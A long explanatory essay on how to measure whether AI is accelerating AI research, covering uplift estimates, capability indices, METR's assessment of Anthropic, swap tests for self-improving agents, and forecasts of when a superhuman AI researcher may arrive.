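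The estimate depends more on the other assumptions. In the simplest version, uplift drops below 2 if coding took up less than a third of researchers' time, or if a line of code is now worth less than half as much as before. Either is possible. A line may be worth less because programmers write more code for the same task when they can use AI, somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much in the 2025 trial. Kwa's colleagues at METR also use AI to write code they would never have written by hand, such as a tool that draws a map of a project's tasks. Another assumption is that researchers divide their time to produce the most research, but some may write more code because it has become more fun.

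Kwa still thinks the uplift is probably above 2, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate, partly because AI must also help with work other than coding. Others at METR disagree. Kwa and Redwood Research disagree mainly about how much the additional code is worth. Timing doesn't explain the gap between their estimates, because Anthropic's engineers were already merging 5.8 times as much code in the first quarter of 2026, which gives an uplift of 2.4 in the same model. To get Redwood Research's 1.55, all that code would have to be worth only 2.4 times as much as the code engineers wrote before AI.

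The three estimates of uplift are closer together when converted into overall progress. The table applies Redwood Research's formula to each one, using Redwood's preferred exponent for labour and the two alternatives it considers somewhat plausible.

| Uplift | Exponent 0.3 | Exponent 0.55 | Exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 (Redwood Research's guess) | 1.09 | 1.18 | 1.24 |
| 2.83 (Kwa's simplest model) | 1.24 | 1.51 | 1.71 |
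| 4 (Anthropic's poll) | 1.34 | 1.76 | 2.09 |

Overall progress doubles in only one of the nine cases, so a large uplift is compatible with Anthropic's statement that AI had not doubled the company's pace of progress. In August 2026 Anthropic still thought its research was less than twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). But Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take an uplift of about 40, roughly ten times what it had observed. Under Redwood Research's formula, an uplift of 5.3 would be enough. Anthropic's estimate would be right if the exponent for labour were about 0.25, so that progress depended mostly on computing power. Anthropic hasn't published the calculation behind its estimate.

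### A design that would answer the objections

A company could avoid most of the refusals by comparing its newest model with the previous one instead of with no AI. Staff who won't go back to writing code by hand might accept last year's model for a week. If three such comparisons in a row each showed a 1.3-fold gain, the total gain would be about 2.2-fold, assuming the gains multiply.

The experiment would randomly assign whole teams to one model or the other, since colleagues share tools and code. Teams would choose their own tasks after learning which model they had, because part of AI's effect is on which tasks researchers choose. Researchers from other teams would then judge how valuable the results were without knowing which model had been used. Unfinished work would count against the model the team used. METR has considered short, intensive experiments with higher pay, and a company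 could go further by making participation part of the job.

The trial wouldn't need to be enormous. Suppose the value of a researcher's output typically varies by a factor of two from week to week. An 80 percent chance of detecting a 1.3-fold gain would then require about 112 researcher-weeks with each model, which 56 people could supply in a month by spending two weeks on each. Detecting a doubling would require about 16 researcher-weeks with each model. Assigning whole teams rather than individuals would raise these numbers, since members of a team tend to have good and bad weeks at the same time. The value of some research also takes months to become clear, so the judges would have to look at the results again later.

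To learn about overall progress, the company could also vary computing power by giving some teams twice their usual number of chips. If a team's output rises by 37 percent when its chips double, the exponent for computing power is 0.45, the value Redwood Research assumes. The company could then use a measured exponent instead of a guess, though it couldn't learn from small teams how much the largest training runs limit progress.

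A survey could then cover more people at little cost. It would ask about value, define each quantity with an example, and let people enter any number. METR suggests prioritising managers or people who study productivity over individual staff, while Redwood Research most wants to hear from employees who understand the different definitions in detail. An outside organisation should run the survey under a neutral title, treat all respondents the same in any follow-up, and report missing answers as missing. Everyone in the trial should also take the survey. If they estimate a 2-fold gain but the trial measured a 1.4-fold gain, the company knows roughly how far to correct everyone else's answers, at least until the next model changes how people work.

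## Measuring whether AI progress has sped up and whether AI is the cause

Even a perfect measurement of uplift wouldn't show how fast a company's models are improving, because that also depends on chips, hiring and training methods. To measure that speed directly, researchers need one scale for models from different years. A single benchmark can't provide it for long, because models score close to zero on a new test, climb within a year or two, and then all end up near the maximum.

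### How a capabilities index works

A capabilities index combines many benchmarks into one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Cunningham and colleagues used in their model of the software loop, borrows its method from item response theory, a set of statistical tools for comparing students who have answered different exam questions. Each model has an ability C and each benchmark has a difficulty D. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

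1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where α describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. A computer program searches for the abilities, difficulties and values of α that together come closest to all the scores on record.

Suppose α is 0.1 for two benchmarks, and the easier one has a difficulty of 130. Model P scores 50 percent on it, so P's ability is 130. Model Q scores 73 percent, so Q's ability is 140. Q also takes the harder benchmark and scores 27 percent, so that benchmark's difficulty is 150. Model R takes only the harder benchmark and scores 50 percent, so R's ability is 150. R is therefore 20 points ahead of P, even though the two never took the same test. The reference page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the method works from any subset of benchmarks, so nobody has to run every model on every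 test.

Scores near the top of a benchmark are hard to interpret. In this example, a model that scores 99 percent is 7 points ahead of one that scores 98 percent, and a few errors in the answer key could create or hide that difference. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when models score so high that it no longer separates them.

The formula also assumes a particular distribution of task difficulty, because a score is roughly the share of a benchmark's tasks that a model can do. Under the formula above, moving from 90 to 95 percent takes 1.8 times as much additional ability as moving from 50 to 60 percent. If difficulties follow an ordinary bell curve, it takes 1.4 times as much, and if far more tasks are extremely easy or extremely hard than a bell curve implies, it can take 10 times as much. The same test results can therefore produce a straight trend or a bent one, depending on the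 distribution assumed, which is a practical version of Chalmers's point about rescaling.

Anthropic has its own version of the index, the AECI. According to the article *Epoch AI* on the same reference site, the AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic. Few scores connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so AECI and ECI scores can't be compared directly.

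### How to find a break in the trend

To look for acceleration, an analyst plots each model's score against its date, then fits one straight line to the scores before a chosen month and another to those from that month on. The ratio of the second slope to the first measures the acceleration. The analyst can estimate the ratio's uncertainty by repeating the fit many times, each time shifting the scores at random within their margins of error. These margins can be wide, as with Epoch AI's score of 154 for Gemini 3 Pro, which has an interval from 151.5 to 158.4.

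Two lines always fit past data at least as well as one, because they can follow random ups and downs more closely. An analyst who picks the month of the break after looking at the graph can easily find a break that isn't there. To guard against this, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to past data and compared how well each one predicted data left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability.

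The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before. METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that models can complete, began growing 40 percent faster in October 2024. Epoch AI connects these changes with reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to be a likely cause. The pace of progress can therefore nearly double without AI doing the research.

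### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed study of a single company is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. The evaluators were at the company from 12 August to 29 October and did about as much work as 2.5 full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power used for training, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave the evaluators free use of its models during the work.

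The data included scores for models that Anthropic had not released. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR also learned when models became available to most Anthropic employees, so it could put released and unreleased models on one timeline. METR did not ask for or receive access to the unreleased models, so it couldn't check their scores by running its own tests.

Anthropic's redactions cover most of the evidence METR found most informative, including important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR writes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it, so it may not settle the matter.

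METR also disclosed two possible sources of bias. One team member had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. The second was that criticising redactions could affect METR's future access to companies.

### How much faster

METR estimates that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa points out that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models.

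Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the assumed distribution of task difficulty. METR said most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration, so the benchmark scores alone are weaker evidence of a speed-up than the confidence interval suggests.

METR judges that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the team agreed, but not everyone. The judgement also draws on redacted evidence, so it can be firmer than the published scores alone would justify.

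Anthropic's own estimate was similar. Its public August report put the speed-up below 2, the factor Anthropic uses as a warning threshold. According to Brinsa, the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, but none of these estimates is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

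The shape of the change is also uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that the public models alone would fit a single jump at Mythos Preview, with the same pace before and after. The unreleased models don't fit that pattern, and including them raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits the data well. In that case, part of the gain happened only once, and the continuing pace would be only 1.63 times the earlier one.

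The measured speedup also depends on the baseline. In dprkay's account of the graph, Anthropic's recent models gain about 29 points a year, which implies a pace of about 15 points a year before October 2025. METR warns that this earlier period may have been unusually slow for Anthropic. If the company's normal pace was 19 points a year, progress would have sped up by a factor of only about 1.5.

### Why other developers' models lower the estimate

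When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, so 1.4 may be closer to the truth. Alternatively, other developers may have tuned their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic has. Their scores would then overstate their models' abilities, and including them could hide some of Anthropic's real acceleration.

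The history of the field suggests another possibility. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, almost exactly when the field as a whole sped up, according to Epoch AI. In a comment on METR's report, posted in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist (2024) observes that OpenAI's models were responsible for that earlier acceleration. Anthropic's models showed no speed-up in 2024. They sped up in late 2025, by about as much as OpenAI's had, which put Anthropic in the lead.

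So Anthropic may have doubled its pace partly by catching up, while progress in the world's best models sped up by less. The estimate for Anthropic alone is more useful for judging whether one company's research is getting faster, and the one that includes other developers is better for judging AI as a whole.

### Rival explanations for the speed-up

METR thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of it by October 2026. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. At least five things other than AI could also explain the speed-up.

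METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's chief science officer supports this view in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), writing that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and public estimates of training compute have typically been too high.

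Kaplan's statement covers most models, so Mythos Preview, where the public scores jump, could still be an exception. We also can't tell from it what caused the algorithmic progress, since people, chips and AI all contribute to the research behind better algorithms. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so it is the next explanation to consider.

**More computing power for experiments.** Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips. Suppose AI doubles the productivity of researchers and the company also doubles the computing power for their experiments. Under Redwood Research's formula, software progress becomes

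2^0.55 × 2^0.45 = 1.46 × 1.37 = 2

times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, AI contributes 55 percent of the gain and the additional chips contribute 45 percent. If METR's 80 percent for AI includes both effects, AI itself accounts for only 44 percent of the acceleration and research computing power for 36 percent.

METR's statement about training runs doesn't rule this out, because experiments use separate computing power. However, Tadepalli infers the growth in research computing power from Anthropic's incentives, assuming that the cost of each additional unit doesn't rise as the company uses more. If chips are scarce, Anthropic would have added fewer than the calculation implies. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a summary of the essay, AI's share would return to 80 percent only if the cost of an additional unit rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling.

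If Anthropic moved chips to research because AI had made experiments easier to write, AI indirectly caused the effect of those chips too. That effect counts in a test of the wider economic loop but not in a test of the software loop.

One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. But the company was also hiring during the earlier period, so hiring can explain the speed-up only if the number of researchers has grown faster than before. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that it has kept growing at about the same rate. Cotra works at METR but did not contribute to the assessment or see the redacted parts.

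nostalgebraist asks why we shouldn't attribute Anthropic's acceleration to large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, a new training method that OpenAI adopted earlier. OpenAI's pace also roughly doubled, and nobody credited coding agents for that. This fits METR's view that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025.

Kaplan's data show how much reinforcement learning can raise a model's AECI score. They compare AECI scores with pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, lists GPT-4o at 127 and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 at 142.5, though both have a loss of about 0.904. The 15.5-point difference is about a year of progress at Anthropic's old pace. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss of about 0.876 but scored only 137.

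The same data raise a problem for nostalgebraist's explanation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scored 140, while its predecessor scored 133 with almost the same loss. Anthropic was therefore apparently already gaining from better reinforcement learning eight months before the break. For the explanation to hold, Anthropic must have greatly expanded this training in late 2025, which is possible but would have to appear in its records.

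**Tuning to benchmarks.** A company can raise its scores by training on tasks that resemble the tests. METR suggests that Anthropic may do this less than its competitors, but also warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. A constant amount of tuning raises all scores without changing the slope, so tuning would look like acceleration only if it had increased. According to nostalgebraist, the break in Anthropic's trend also appears in the public ECI, so a problem with the company's internal tests can't fully explain it.

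### What METR's 80 percent implies

METR guesses that AI causes "perhaps" 80 percent of the current acceleration and calls this judgement substantially uncertain. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR cited no decisive evidence. Outsiders can't check the estimate because, as Cotra notes, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI.

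It also has more than one meaning. If progress is twice as fast as before, the pace has risen from 1 to 2. Dividing the increase by addition gives AI 80 percent of the extra 1, so AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8. But causes of growth often multiply. In that case, AI's contribution is

2^0.8 = 1.74

and the other factors contribute 2^0.2, or 1.15. Multiplied together, they give 2. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, similarly estimate that AI has made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

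The choice between addition and multiplication matters much less than the uncertainty in the overall pace and in AI's share. The table shows how much faster AI alone would have made progress, using METR's figure of 80 percent and the 44 percent implied by Tadepalli's argument.

| AI's share of the acceleration | Overall pace 1.3 | Overall pace 2 | Overall pace 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent, by addition | 1.24 | 1.80 | 2.60 |
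| 80 percent, by multiplication | 1.23 | 1.74 | 2.41 |
| 44 percent, by addition | 1.13 | 1.44 | 1.88 |
| 44 percent, by multiplication | 1.12 | 1.36 | 1.62 |

Under Redwood Research's formula for overall progress, progress 1.74 times as fast requires an uplift of about 3.9, close to the fourfold median in Anthropic's March survey. By October, staff estimated in informal Slack polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Under the same formula, a 12-fold uplift would make progress almost three times as fast, which is at the upper end of what METR considers plausible. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence because employees had voted with emoji reactions.

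Cotra thinks an uplift of about 10 may be necessary for the acceleration METR found. Overall progress depends on both algorithms and training runs, so doubling it through algorithms alone means algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour must then become four to nine times as productive, because the required uplift is the square of the speed-up. Faster research also uses up easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. These assumptions put Cotra's estimate far above 3.9. The polls would fit METR's finding under Cotra's model but imply much faster progress under Redwood's, so they don't provide an independent check on the 80 percent.

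The interviews suggest how AI could be speeding up research. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because coding a single idea could take up to two days, and that with AI they test many more ideas. However, METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life".

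The timing makes it hard to argue that AI has been the main cause all along. According to Anthropic, Claude led under 1 percent of the company's research and development work in February 2026, four months after the break, and 26 percent in August. AI can help a lot without leading, but its contribution must have been much smaller at the beginning than at the end. METR's account allows for this, because it has other factors starting the acceleration and AI taking over later. If the pace stayed constant after October 2025, those other factors must have faded about as quickly as AI's contribution grew, which could happen if a new training method produced its largest gains early. Otherwise the pace must have kept rising, which a single straight line through the period can't show.

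### Whether checkable tasks are a fair measure

METR's conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, and METR says the connection to broader real-world ability is uncertain. Models are easiest to train on problems whose answers a program can check, and most benchmarks consist of such problems. An index could therefore accelerate while models improve no faster at work that is hard to grade.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the time horizon for easily verified software tasks is about 20 times longer than for METR's set of tasks. The author had expected a factor of only about 4. A constant 20-fold gap wouldn't make the acceleration misleading, because both time horizons would be growing at the same rate. But if the gap has widened recently, progress on easily verified tasks exaggerates progress elsewhere.

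People who take the acceleration seriously can reply that AI research includes a lot of checkable work. A program can measure whether a model's loss has fallen or its code runs faster, so an AI that is good only at such tasks could still help build a better AI. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) says that progress in verifiable domains, and its implications for AI research, helped change his mind about how soon superintelligence will arrive. He had expected it to take most of a decade, but now thinks AIs as good as the best human AI researchers are a couple of years away, or possibly only months.

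The reply is persuasive for hill-climbing, where agents have already outperformed people on some problems. It is less so for choosing questions and recognising when an experiment is too weak, which were the main problems in the shadow evaluations. Even if the reply is right, it only explains why AI research may accelerate and doesn't make the AECI a measure of general ability.

Researchers could test the objection by building a second index from tasks that experts grade by hand. If both indices started rising faster at the same time and by similar amounts, tuning models to checkable tasks would be an unlikely explanation for the acceleration METR found. If only the automatically graded index did, the acceleration would be real but limited to tasks that can be graded automatically.

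### Data that would identify the cause

Each explanation predicts something different about a company's records.

| Explanation | What the data should show if it is correct |
|---|---|
| Larger training runs | The acceleration disappears when models trained with equal computing power are compared |
| More experiments | Research computing power started growing faster before the scores did |
| More staff | The number of researchers started growing faster before the scores did |
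| New training method | Retraining an old model with the new method reproduces most of the gain |
| Tuning to benchmarks | Gains are much smaller on tests the developer has never seen |
| AI doing research | Teams with newer AI models produce more improvements from the same number of people and chips |

Records of computing power would be the easiest to collect. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log the chip-hours and purpose of every workload, such as research or serving customers. The log is meant to verify a slowdown in AI development, but it would also show whether research computing power grew as Tadepalli assumes. Anthropic has published a snapshot of its computing allocation, but explaining a break in October 2025 would require figures that start well before that month.

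No outside group has yet checked Anthropic's figures. METR planned to examine how the company divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion.

With such records, an analyst could divide up the acceleration. Suppose that, compared with its earlier trend, a company has 1.3 times as many researchers, twice as much computing power for experiments, and an uplift of 3 from AI. Redwood Research's formula gives

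1.3^0.55 × 2^0.45 × 3^0.55 = 2.9

so algorithms improve 2.9 times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, AI accounts for 57 percent of this gain, computing power for 29 percent and staff for 14 percent. If the measured speed-up were much larger than 2.9, a new training method or an error in the formula could explain the difference. The uplift would have to come from a trial, because overestimating it would give AI credit for the other factors.

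The company could also list the improvements that went into each new model, estimate how much each improvement added, and record what AI contributed to it. For a new training method, the record would show whether AI helped find the method or only wrote the code to test it. The record should include when staff gained access to each AI model. dprkay expects a fairly long delay before a model's help shows up in later models, so gains that appear as soon as staff get access to a model probably have another cause.

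Comparing companies may help even if none releases internal records. OpenAI's researchers also began relying heavily on agents in 2026, and OpenAI had already sped up in 2024 through reasoning training. If AI assistance is the main cause of Anthropic's current pace, OpenAI's trend should bend upward a second time. nostalgebraist sees only one bend for each company so far, although models that benefited from the summer's agents may have only recently begun to appear.

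## Testing whether each generation shortens the next

AI may have sped up progress only once. For AI to keep speeding it up, each generation of models has to be better than the last at producing its successor. Researchers can test this directly by giving several generations the same task of improving a model.

### Equal budgets and an equal start

A company could give three of its models, each six months newer than the last, the same AI system to improve, with the same tools, chip time and money. This would show whether the newer models are better at improving AI. The company could then give the three improved systems the same task, to see whether the system improved by the newest model is also the best at this task. The second stage only works if the starting system is capable of research, which rules out a very small model.

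Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, define a swap test as a comparison in which an earlier and a later improver start from the same point with equal budgets. One swap test can show that the later improver is better. To support a claim that gains compound, they would require the total cost and repeated swap tests in which the improvers' gains keep growing.

Each improver has to start from the same system, because otherwise the improver and the system it works on would change together. The invented figures below show how many points each improver adds on the same budget.

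| | Old starting system | New starting system |
|---|---|---|
| Old improver | 10 | 6 |
| New improver | 15 | 9 |

The new improver adds 1.5 times as much to either system as the old one does. But the new system is harder to improve, and each improver adds only 0.6 times as much to it as to the old system. A company's history contains only the 10 and the 9, since the old improver worked on the old system and the new improver on the new one. Someone who saw only those two numbers might conclude that AI had become worse at improving AI.

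Progress is slowing in this example, because 1.5 × 0.6 is 0.9, which is less than 1. If the new improver were twice as good as the old one, the product would be 1.2 and progress would speed up. The growth equation describes the same two opposing effects, better research and harder ideas. A swap test compares only the numbers in a column, so an assessor also has to compare the numbers in a row to learn how much harder the next step has become.

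### Why release dates are a poor substitute

Counting the months between releases is much easier, but companies choose release dates for many reasons. They can split one large improvement into three releases, delay a finished model for safety tests, or keep it for their own staff. One of Anthropic's charts has two entries for Mythos Preview, one for employee access and one for the release. The date of employee access matters more for the loop because that is when the model could begin to help with research.

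*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* models the relevant interval as the time it takes for a gain in capability to improve research and for that research to produce a better, validated successor. A company could shorten this interval by testing its models less thoroughly, and generations would arrive sooner even if no model had become any better at research.

### From 3 times to 52 times

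The closest published result to the first half of the test comes from Anthropic. The company gives each new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

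This is good evidence that newer models are better at a kind of work that AI developers do. The task and the starting code stayed the same, and the difference is far too large for ordinary variation between runs to explain. But Anthropic itself warns that the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. Companies have already optimised the code for their largest models. When METR's agents worked on NanoGPT, which many programmers had already made fast, they soon ran out of easy improvements.

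Anthropic's essay doesn't say how much time or computing power each model used, so Mythos Preview may have tried many more versions than Opus 4. It also gives a human figure only for reaching 4 times, so we don't know how far a skilled person would get in a week.

The essay gives only the first and last results in the series. The speed-up doubled every 2.7 months on average between them, but it takes at least three results to see whether the doubling time is shrinking. The second half of the test is missing because the product is a faster training program, which can't improve anything by itself.

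*RSI Arena* (2026) comes closer to building a successor. Ten frontier models, working as agents, each had six days and the same budget to post-train the same base model. No person selected the training data or wrote the code. *RSI Arena* then compared the resulting models using twenty benchmarks and a panel of human users, and each agent had three more days to improve its model with the users' feedback. Researchers could turn this into a test of generations by entering one company's successive models. They would still need to have the finished models do the next round of training, which the original agents do in *RSI Arena*.

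### Agents that rewrite their own code

Training a large language model costs too much for most researchers to repeat many times, so they have built loops that change only the model's harness, the program around it that supplies tools, memory and instructions.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with one simple coding agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked an agent from an archive of earlier versions, and that agent studied its own test results and rewrote its own code. The best agent's score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repair tasks, rose from 20 to 50 percent. Among other changes, the agents gave themselves more precise editing tools and began making several attempts at a task and choosing the best. The system did not change the language model's weights or the rules for keeping agents in the archive and picking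 the next one to modify.

The researchers also ran a version in which the original agent wrote every change. The agents in this version improved at first, but the gains soon tapered off, so letting the improver change helped over the run as a whole. That doesn't prove that later agents were better improvers, because the two runs soon contained different agents to improve. The researchers assumed that an agent with a higher coding score is also better at improving itself, since rewriting an agent is a coding task.

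In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how well improvers could improve agents in a new field, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The improvers had previously worked on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots. The researchers held each improver fixed, let it produce up to 50 new agents, and measured how much better the best of them was than the agent it started with. Improvers from the Darwin Gödel Machine produced almost no improvement, even though the researchers had adapted that system by hand to the two earlier fields.

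Hyperagents, which can also rewrite the procedure they use to make changes, did much better. They had given themselves lasting memory and a way to track performance, and both were still useful in the new field. After a further experiment, the researchers attributed nearly all of the benefit to the improver rather than to the grading agent that came with it. This is some of the best evidence that an AI system has become better at improving others. But the original grading agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so an improver could gain points by fixing the format. The language models and the evaluation also stayed fixed, and the researchers say their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

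### What AIDE² showed

AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI, rewrites agents that do AI research. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, an outer agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 proposed 99 rewrites of an inner agent running on Gemini 3 Flash. Over eight days the system accepted seven of them, and the inner agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years scored 0.749. The accepted rewrites changed how the inner agent searched for solutions and how it summarised its earlier attempts. Both language models, the outer agent, the spending limit for each task and the rule for accepting changes stayed the same.

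Seven successive improvements sound like a loop gathering speed, but chance alone can produce such a series. Chen, Zhu and Zheng calculate what happens when no proposal is any better than the original. If the scores contain random errors and the loop accepts every new record, the expected number of acceptances is

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1)

for N proposals, which is 4.2 for 99 proposals. The final score will on average be 2.5 standard deviations of the error above the first one. In AIDE²'s case, an error of 0.03 would be enough to produce the whole rise. Two more complete runs accepted two and four rewrites, so the average over the three runs was 4.3, almost exactly what chance predicts.

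The calculation assumes independent errors, but real errors on a shared set of tasks are correlated. The improvement was also real. On four benchmarks not used for selection, the final agent beat the original and matched or exceeded the one built by people. One of these benchmarks was about weather forecasting, which the selection tasks didn't cover. These outside tests are the main evidence that the agent improved, and the number of accepted rewrites adds little. The rewrites also didn't come faster over time. AIDE² accepted them at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, and the last took 22 proposals to find.

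Because the same outer agent proposed every rewrite, the successive gains don't show that the rewritten agents were better at improving other agents. Weco tested that separately, in what it called an ignition test, by putting the best agent from the first 50 steps in charge of the outer loop and comparing it with the human-built agent that had run it before. Both started from the same inner agent and made 50 proposals in each of three runs. The discovered agent's final grade averaged 0.780, and the human-built agent's averaged 0.782.

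The discovered agent approached its final grade after about 20 steps, and the human-built one after about 40. If that difference were reliable, the loop would have produced an improver that works twice as fast. Weco considers the result inconclusive because the runs varied too much, and more runs would have been too expensive. The test does suggest that the discovered agent was not much worse at the job than the human-built one.

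*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) compares an original improver with an updated one on the same system, with the same budget. Its experiments also suggest that stronger models don't automatically gain more from improving themselves. Six frontier models improved their own harnesses and gained between 5.6 and 9.2 points on a benchmark of computer tasks, averaging 7.3. A smaller model whose weights the researchers could also change gained 8.3. Stronger models may have less room to improve, which is why a swap test has each improver work on the same system rather than on itself.

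Such tests are rare. Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 90 studies from before mid-October 2026 in which researchers described their own system as recursively self-improving. In 26 of them, the researchers claimed that the system had become better at making improvements. Twenty-three of those 26 reported some related comparison, but only four compared an earlier and a later version of the improver from the same starting point and with equal budgets. Only 22 percent of the 90 studies repeated the whole improvement loop and checked the results of at least two repeats.

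Wu, Xu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey* (September 2026). They examine whether a system gets better at its tasks, keeps those gains, and improves how it produces updates. They found that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones, but that existing studies do not yet establish "unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement". Their conclusion is based on published experiments, mostly on harnesses, and a company may have stronger evidence from training its own models.

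### Cotra's extrapolation

Since nobody has published the full test, forecasters infer the strength of the loop from the overall pace. Cotra starts with METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, and infers an uplift of about 10, which Cotra compares to researchers experiencing ten days for every day that passes outside.

A tenfold uplift produces better models sooner, and those models raise the uplift further, so progress speeds up again. Cotra argues that naively extrapolating this cycle implies superintelligence within a year.

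A simplified calculation, not Cotra's own, shows how much depends on that step. In the past year, Anthropic's models gained about as much as they would have in two years at the old pace. The calculation assumes that the pace doubles again each time models gain that much.

| Assumption | Progress in the next 12 months, in years at the old pace | Progress becomes infinite after |
|---|---|---|
| The pace stays at twice the old one | 2.0 | Never |
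| The pace doubles with every four old years of progress | 2.5 | 35 months |
| The pace doubles with every two old years of progress | 3.4 | 17 months |

No real technology reaches infinity, but the table still shows why two people who accept METR's estimate can disagree by years. All three rows start from the same pace, and the first two would look fairly similar over twelve months, even though only the second leads to an explosion.

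The forecast therefore depends on uplift continuing to grow fast enough. By Cotra's own reasoning, uplift has to keep rising just to hold the new pace. It has to rise much more to double the pace again. If two thirds of progress comes from algorithms, as Redwood Research assumes, and labour and experiments matter equally, as Cotra assumes, then algorithms have to improve 2.5 times as fast to reach a pace of 2, which takes an uplift of about 6. To reach a pace of 4, they have to improve 5.5 times as fast, which takes an uplift of about 30. These uplift figures don't include the extra uplift needed because ideas get harder to find.

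Growth on that scale is conceivable. Anthropic's staff estimated a fourfold uplift in March 2026 and about a twelvefold one in October. If uplift kept tripling every seven months, a fivefold rise would take about ten months. But the first estimate came from a survey and the second from emoji votes, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of the growth.

### The AI Futures Project's new dates

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. The group forecasts when AI will become a "superhuman AI researcher", which roughly means that a company would rather keep its AI and dismiss all its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest in the group, gave a 50 percent chance of reaching this point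 before 2029. In November, after METR's report, everyone who wrote the group's update thought it would probably happen in 2027.

Lifland and colleagues, who put the speed-up from AI at 1.7-fold, estimate the date in several ways.

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the rise in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
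| Extend the growth in the uplift that each point on the capabilities index adds | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of their own uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Run the group's full model and keep only the futures that match the 1.7 | February 2027 (median) |

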